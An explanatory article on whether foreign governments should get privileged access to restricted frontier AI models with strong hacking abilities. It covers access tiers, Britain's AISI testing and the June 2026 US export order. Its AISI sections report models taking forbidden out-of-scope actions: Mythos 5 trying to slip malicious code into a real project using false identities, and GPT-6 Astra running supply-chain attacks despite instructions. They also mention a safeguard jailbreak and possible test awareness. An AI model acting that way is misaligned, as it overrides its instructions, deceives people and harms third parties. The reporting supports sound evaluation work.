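# Whether foreign governments should get privileged access to restricted frontier AI models

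## What restricted models are, and what governments ask for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers have usually offered these models to anyone willing to pay. But since April 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted several of their strongest models to chosen users, mainly because the models are good at breaking into software. Some restrictions come from the developer and others from its home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based.

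Other governments have asked for privileged access, which means access that is earlier, deeper or subject to fewer safeguards than the public's. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Some of these governments received privileged access, some waited months, and some had it and lost it. Whether they should have it depends a good deal on what they are asking for, since "access" can mean anything from a phone call to a copy of the model.

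### Why a developer withholds a model

The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and that is unusually good at computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker crash or take over a system. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

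After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, which is code that makes the flaw do something useful. The jump in ability was larger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and had one by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

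According to Carlini and colleagues, the model gained this ability through general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic did not train it specifically to do this, so other developers can expect their models to gain the same ability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimated that this was 6 to 12 months away.

The argument for withholding is therefore that defenders who use the model first can fix flaws before attackers find them. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, but they think attackers could gain in the short run if developers release them carelessly. Anthropic also lacked safeguards it trusted to stop misuse without blocking legitimate security work.

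Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, which can later prove that the company held a given finding on a given date but reveal nothing in the meantime. Human reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they examined, which is decent evidence, though it comes from the company selling the model. Carlini and colleagues say that one of the three discoveries in the April announcement, a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, is not critical and is probably hard to exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, go further and suggest that some developers' warnings about dangerous models are part of a publicity campaign by firms that must raise enormous sums. To find out who was right, a government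 needed access to the model, either directly or through someone it trusted.

### Who got Mythos, and what Fable changed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Members were to scan their own code and the open-source code they depend on, fix the flaws they found, and share lessons where they could.

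None of the named partners is a government. Anthropic chose organisations whose software is used across much of the world, so a ministry in Berlin or Canberra benefits indirectly when it installs their updates, but gets no help with software it wrote itself. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, and in October it merged Glasswing into the wider Cyber Verification Program.

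Anthropic's restrictions now apply to a version of its model with fewer safeguards, rather than to the model itself. On 9 June, a week after writing that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release, Anthropic announced that it now had them and launched two products built on one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing members received it. The newest pair, introduced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026),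 keeps this design.

In April, an outside government had to ask for access to the model itself. Since June, it has mostly had to ask only for the version without the blocks, or for early access to either version. Three days after the June launch, however, a US order cut off foreign users, and Anthropic switched off both products for everyone.

### Forms of access, from weakest to strongest

Even a government without access to Mythos Preview can read its model card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card is 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

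A briefing adds the chance to ask questions. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was at this stage in April. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the agency's president, Claudia Plattner, told Politico that talks with Anthropic had given the BSI insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. After a briefing, an agency can warn network operators and prepare them for a large number of patches, but it cannot check what the developer told it. The developer risks little as long as it keeps to generalities. Sharing specifics is riskier, because an intelligence service that learns of an unpatched flaw can exploit it as easily as report it, and the home government's own systems may contain the same flaw.

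The next thing governments ask for is access to the results of tests someone else has run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos Preview and published an assessment within days of the announcement. Such results let a government compare models on fixed tasks, using evidence from someone other than the seller. But the tests have limits, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The developer risks an unwelcome finding. The unpublished details are sensitive for both the developer and its home government because they amount to a list of what the model can break and how.

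API access means using the model over a network while its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay with the developer. The developer can log the use and cut it off. If the safeguards are on, a government can use the model for ordinary work and test whether the safeguards can be defeated, which matters if the product is about to reach its citizens. It learns little about the model's underlying dangerous abilities unless it gets past the safeguards. The developer risks distillation and the leak of any jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that a tester finds.

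Lifting the safeguards changes a great deal, and by degrees. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives figures from a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5, with five attempts at each of ten simulated multistage cyber operations:

| Safeguard setting | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
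| Defense Access (lowest tier) | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access (middle tier) | 0 of 50 | 34 |

An agency that reports having "access" therefore tells us little unless it names the tier. At the middle tier, it can attack its own systems so that it can repair them, and see what an attacker with the same model could do. The developer's risk is that the agency, or someone who steals its account, will use the model to attack others. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* reflect that risk. Government teams may apply, but the middle tier allows at most 75 users and the top tier 25. Both tiers require background checks and tight control of devices, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

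Access has drawbacks for governments too. Members must, with some exceptions, let Anthropic retain data on their use, so an agency that scans its own code may leave a record of its weak points with a foreign company. The top tier covers power grids and government administrative networks, among other things, and Anthropic reviews applicants for it together with the US government. A foreign government that wanted to use that tier to run test attacks on its own ministries would first have to explain its plans to the US government.

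On-site testing puts evaluators inside the developer's own systems. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to admit Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on these terms. All four are private evaluators, but the arrangement suggests what a state tester might see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers. Officials with this access could judge how a model came to behave as it does and whether the developer would notice if it misbehaved. However, the developer would have to expose its trade secrets, and its home government would have to let foreign officials near know-how that it may regard as a strategic asset. On-site testing is also more useful for learning about a model than for using it, and doesn't help a ministry scan its own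 software.

The strongest form of access is a copy of the weights. A government that holds one can run the model without the developer, if it has the computing power, and can remove the safeguards with further training. The developer has no log of how the copy is used, and the home government cannot later switch it off. Outside governments want this independence, but others object to it because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Governments can already download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but these lag behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws, the skill at issue. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in with any of 41 browser flaws. The best closed models, running with safeguards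 disabled, averaged about twenty.

### Three kinds of recipient

Government bodies also differ in what they want from the same model, so an argument about access that works for a testing institute can fail for a cyber agency or a regulator.

A testing institute such as AISI measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It needs the model before release, when its findings can still lead to changes. It also needs the safeguards off for part of the work, because otherwise it would be testing the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. It needs access only for a short time, and developers get expert criticism before launch in return. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI was among the outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The case for giving an institute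 access depends on its competence and discretion, so it will not apply to every government that founds one.

Cyber agencies such as the BSI and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, are customers. They protect networks and want a model they can run on real code month after month. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes ENISA using the company's models in this way. A week of testing before launch would be of little use to such an agency. It needs access before attackers have a comparable model, and assurance that no one will cut off that access partway through its work. It also has the most opportunity to misuse the model, because defending a network takes the same skills as attacking one.

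Regulators need to find out whether developers are obeying the law. The main example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It mostly needs documents, test records and honest answers, along with enough access to the model to catch false ones. It does not need access before others, and it does not need to use the model to scan code. But it cannot comfortably depend on an invitation from the company it supervises. The company also knows that a bad finding by the regulator may lead to a penalty, whereas one by a friendly institute would not.

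### The question in its parts

The broadest part of the question is whether a foreign government should get anything the public does not. The answer is different for a briefing than for model weights.

Proposals differ on which governments should get access. According to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wants priority for Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Germany, France, India and China would not get priority. Some people would instead choose governments by their technical skill, or by how many people depend on the systems at risk.

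Timing can matter as much as the form of access. A foreign government may get access before release, on release day, or after the worst flaws are patched, and it may get access before, at the same time as, or after the home government. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for US agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, so any foreign tester now has to schedule its work around that period. The terms of access are also unsettled, including who pays, who keeps the logs, what the recipient may do with its findings, and how much notice it gets before access ends.

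Finally, someone has to decide who gets access. In April, Anthropic made that decision. According to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, by late June OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the norm. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and entities could use the latest models. A White House official disputed this in the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

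## Britain's AI Security Institute as an invited tester

AISI can test American models only with the developers' permission, because no British law requires them to provide access. It has still tested some of the strongest models before public release, often with safeguards off, and has published much of what it found. Its record is the best evidence so far on whether a foreign tester learns anything that the developer and the US government would have missed.

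### How Britain got in

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where several leading developers agreed to let governments test their new models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and it did not specify how long a test could last or what a developer had to do if the testers found a problem. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing the British government on both points. The AI Security Institute announced the same month that its testing of unreleased systems was under way, but Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given it a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Both accounts can be true, because the institute could have started testing with one developer's model.

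The US government, the developers' home government, then helped to widen Britain's access. In April 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, which has since become CAISI, agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. They published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both bodies and wanted to work closely with allied governments that had expertise in machine learning and national security.

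The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and by April 2026 had more than 100, along with £100 million of public funding, according to The Decoder. Some of its researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can pay more than the usual government rates, though its salaries are still below the private sector's (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Legally, the institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is independent of the developers but not of British ministers.

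AISI gets early access somewhat less often than its reputation suggests. By The Decoder's count, it had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, but only three of them before launch.

### Results from simulated attacks

AISI measures hacking ability in two main ways. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, which tests one skill at a time. In a cyber range, a simulated network, the model has to carry out a long attack whose later steps depend on the earlier ones. AISI normally switches off the developer's cyber classifiers for this work.

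The Last Ones, the cyber range that made news in April 2026, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

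The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. The model failed on Cooling Tower, another range, which simulates an industrial site, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also found that the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, so a tester with a small token budget would have underestimated it.

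Within weeks, other models had caught up or gone further. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results for a later version of Mythos Preview, and *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) gives those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December 2026, AISI added results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of runs.

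| Range | Model | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth stopped for unrelated reasons) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

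AISI designed Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route through it. Mathur reports that, because of a setup error, both Astra models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without any login details. The test therefore did not show whether they could have got in from outside. Again, no human team was defending the network.

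The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used it. AISI's forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A government that wants to do this work has to keep building new tests, and one starting from nothing will take a while to learn anything a developer doesn't already know.

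The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may be the most useful of these results. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release, yet it scored 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. AISI's April report had Mythos Preview at 73%, so the three-point gap is too small to read much into. Sceptics cite this kind of result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. One could equally argue that OpenAI should have been more careful. Either way, somebody had to run both models through the same tests with the safeguards off, and Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to give each other that access.

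### Models that went beyond their instructions

AISI also reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cyber skills sometimes tried to cheat without being asked. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them 122 times, with classifiers off and internet access on so that the models could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities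 to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The numbers are small, and AISI's own set-up contributed heavily to the actions. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent events. In some runs, AISI had written the task incorrectly, which gave the model reason to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the models how they could use the internet. AISI also can't say when, or whether, the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. But some runs went wrong even when the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the set-up errors do not fully explain the models' behaviour.

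This was both a serious finding about two American models and a serious accident by a foreign government's tester. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a well-known blog on AI, introduced the news with "It happened again" and described AISI as having accidentally attacked other companies. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. It was also slow to tell one of the companies involved. OpenAI (2026) dates the notice to 3 August, six days after the alert.

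A developer could reasonably conclude that every extra tester with an unrestricted model is one more place where something can escape. But it would be hard to hold this against AISI in particular, because others have had similar accidents. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet, and a real website, from a test run by Irregular, a private security company. Anthropic and OpenAI had also had such accidents in their own evaluations. The incident is a reason not to give this access to a new institute without a security team, even if its intentions are good. AISI has since tightened its network controls and said it would monitor evaluations as they run.

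Two months later AISI published the results of a test that drew on such incidents. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI placed it in a simulation where it could attack software outside the scope of its task. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people's systems depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra still occasionally did so after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as permission.

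The main weakness of this test is that Astra may have detected signs that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI says only that it is possible the model would attempt the same thing outside the simulation. The classifiers were also off in this test, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

### The argument from independent expertise

These results support the main argument for giving an outside government early access, which is that a second competent tester will find things the first one missed. How a model behaves depends heavily on the task, the tools and the wording of the instructions, and no single team will think of every combination. The developer also has a product to sell, and the home government may want its country's companies to do well and may prefer to keep a discovery quiet. If an outside tester publishes its findings,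 other governments, customers and rival developers can act on them.

GPT-6 Astra is the best example. At launch, OpenAI described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had some evidence for this. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation built from 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour and Sol received 73. AISI used a different task and found that Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often as Sol. The two results are compatible, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding work and worse when it has a hacking task and a tempting shortcut. But anyone who read only OpenAI's figures would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

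Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment, a figure they take from the annual report of AISI's own ministry. They also think it can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software. In 2026, AISI signed a research agreement with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany.

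If Britain publishes its findings and shares its tools, countries such as Australia and Germany get part of the benefit without having access themselves. That makes the case for adding a third or fourth government as a tester weaker than the case for the second. Each new tester would have to bring something that CAISI and AISI lack. Testing in a language that neither covers well might qualify, but running the same cyber ranges again would not.

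The argument also supports only brief, temporary access for testers. It doesn't justify letting a ministry use the model for its own purposes, let alone handing over the weights.

### What the developers already knew

Some of AISI's best-known results added little to what the developer already knew. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking before AISI published anything about it. Willison (2026) valued AISI's report as independent support for Anthropic's claims. That support was very useful to governments that had no means of checking the claims in April, but it was limited because AISI tested the model on purpose-built targets and did not verify the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software.

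Much the same is true of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own scheme, on 1 September, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model had scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing and had found and used two previously unknown flaws during an internal test. Irregular had also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness, which is in some ways more realistic than a simulated company.

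Private testers like Irregular could in principle provide the second opinion without involving a foreign government. However, Irregular partners with the companies it assesses, and its report on Astra acknowledges OpenAI's commitment to testing and security. AISI is publicly funded and can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of how real attackers work.

CAISI, the US government's tester, is also capable. In July 2025 it found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Combined with another kind of attack, they let CAISI take control of a session about half the time. Public reports don't show how much of AISI's work on Mythos or Astra CAISI had already done. If the overlap is large, AISI's main contribution is publishing its findings, and a developer could match that by agreeing to let CAISI publish its own.

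AISI's findings on unsanctioned behaviour hold up better. The general danger was already known by late July, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. AISI added evidence of an attempt to deceive real people, which it had never seen before, and then a way to measure the tendency in later models.

It is harder to show that any of this changed a decision to release a model. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Politico in April that AISI had already acted on its Mythos findings, but the published account does not specify the action. OpenAI says its work with the two governments has led to stronger safeguards, including those against biological misuse, but that is a change to the product, not to whether or when it was released. OpenAI released Astra after learning the result of AISI's testing. Socket reports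 that the company included AISI's findings in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, but left them out of the launch announcement.

OpenAI could argue that its safeguards covered the problem. AISI agreed that they were designed to, but added that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary. A defender of AISI would say that an adviser whose warnings lead to better safeguards is useful even if no release is ever cancelled. That is fair, but it makes AISI's influence depend on a developer that is already inclined to listen. The public record contains good evidence that AISI finds problems, but much weaker evidence that anyone has to act on its findings.

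### Whether a guest can be frank

An obvious objection is that AISI can't risk offending the companies it tests. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri say, it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. The developer decides which model AISI sees, when, and with which safeguards removed. After the July incident, OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. This was a sensible response to an accident, but it also showed that the company being tested sets many of the test conditions.

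An invited tester has a motive to soften its reports, and AISI's early reports give some reason to suspect that it did. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so customers could not tell which companies' models had been tested. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the report, all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and the anonymity limited direct accountability.

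By 2026 AISI was identifying companies' models in its published findings. It attributed 17 of the 19 live-internet actions to Anthropic's model, and it published a figure for Astra that was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claims about alignment. Neither company excluded AISI afterwards. In November it was among the testers of the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and in December it reported on GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. Developers have their own reasons to keep giving AISI access, since a company that excluded it while its rivals did not would face awkward questions.

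This is decent evidence against the crude version of the objection, in which one bad report ends the relationship. It is weaker evidence against subtler pressure. Most of what AISI publishes concerns capabilities, and a developer may not mind a report that its model is very good at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that warnings about dangerous models double as publicity. That concern applies here too, since a government institute's endorsement is better publicity than a press release. Reports of weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test of AISI's frankness. It has published several, but outsiders cannot know what it found and left out.

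Legal power to test models would make AISI less dependent on developers' invitations, but it would bring other problems. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but that wouldn't cover models not sold in Britain, such as Mythos Preview. Engineers who now discuss a model's weak points with friendly experts might also bring lawyers if the findings could lead to a ban. A modest improvement would be a written agreement, settled before testing starts, that guarantees AISI a minimum period with the model and the right to publish its main findings with any dangerous details removed.

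Such an agreement would bind only the developer. The US government helped bring Britain in in 2024, but Mint reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

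## The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

The September request was milder than the order the US government had issued in June. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order made no exception for anyone in an allied country, including AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. During the 18 days it was in force, foreign governments learned that they could not rely on an American developer's promise of access unless the US government consented.

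### From a quarrel over partners to a worldwide shutdown

The US government had already tried to limit who used Mythos. In the spring, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, bringing the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to concerns about security and computing power. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing the additions with the government. On 2 June it announced about 150 new organisations, about twice as many as in the disputed plan, so the White House's objection had either faded or never had much force.

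President Trump signed his executive order on model review the same day. Lobbying had reportedly cut its voluntary testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order disclaims any mandatory licensing regime, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* points out. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an older law to impose a licence requirement anyway.

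A discovery at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took part in the company's talks with the government about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the order, an administration official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems.

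Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The exploit code makes the jailbreak look somewhat worse than Anthropic suggested, but one demonstration falls far short of the "cyber weapon" Sacks described.

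Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers within hours. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. This is more plausible for Mythos 5, which had a limited number of vetted users, than for Fable 5, which was on general sale. But even for Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to separate American from foreign staff inside each member organisation, and the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

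The order also affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic. The National Law Review explains that many companies build models into their own products, so a foreign agency could lose a tool it had bought from another company. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it only days before.

### American organisations first

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. The first, on 26 June, favoured American organisations over every foreign government.

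| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing members | The public worldwide |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Listed US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Listed US organisations, with talks under way on adding others, including foreign partners | The public worldwide |

More than 100 companies and institutions were on the June list, including many of the largest American firms, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The exemption extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's, so access now depended on an organisation's country rather than a person's nationality. A German engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, for example, but Germany's cybersecurity agency could not.

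Fable 5 stayed off for a few more days, although it was the version with the safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Anthropic's filters.

OpenAI had received no export order, but on the same day it began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the sister models Terra and Luna at the government's request. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) confirms that the preview was limited to the US. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for releases. The effect on foreign governments was much the same as that of Anthropic's shutdown, except that there was no legal order to challenge.

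Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found, and CAISI had reviewed the safeguards. DW, citing a letter Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic had also agreed to actively look for and address security risks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had to meet these conditions to get back online.

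Anthropic still could not freely choose its partners for Mythos 5 and was coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have it. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, now needed government approval through a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary. If the report is right, the government kept much of the control it had gained in June without keeping the export order.

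### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. It usually publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether they need a licence.

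BIS can restrict exports quickly by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

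Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second power an odd choice, because the order applied to people from every country and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

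The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer from France, the law treats that as an export to France.

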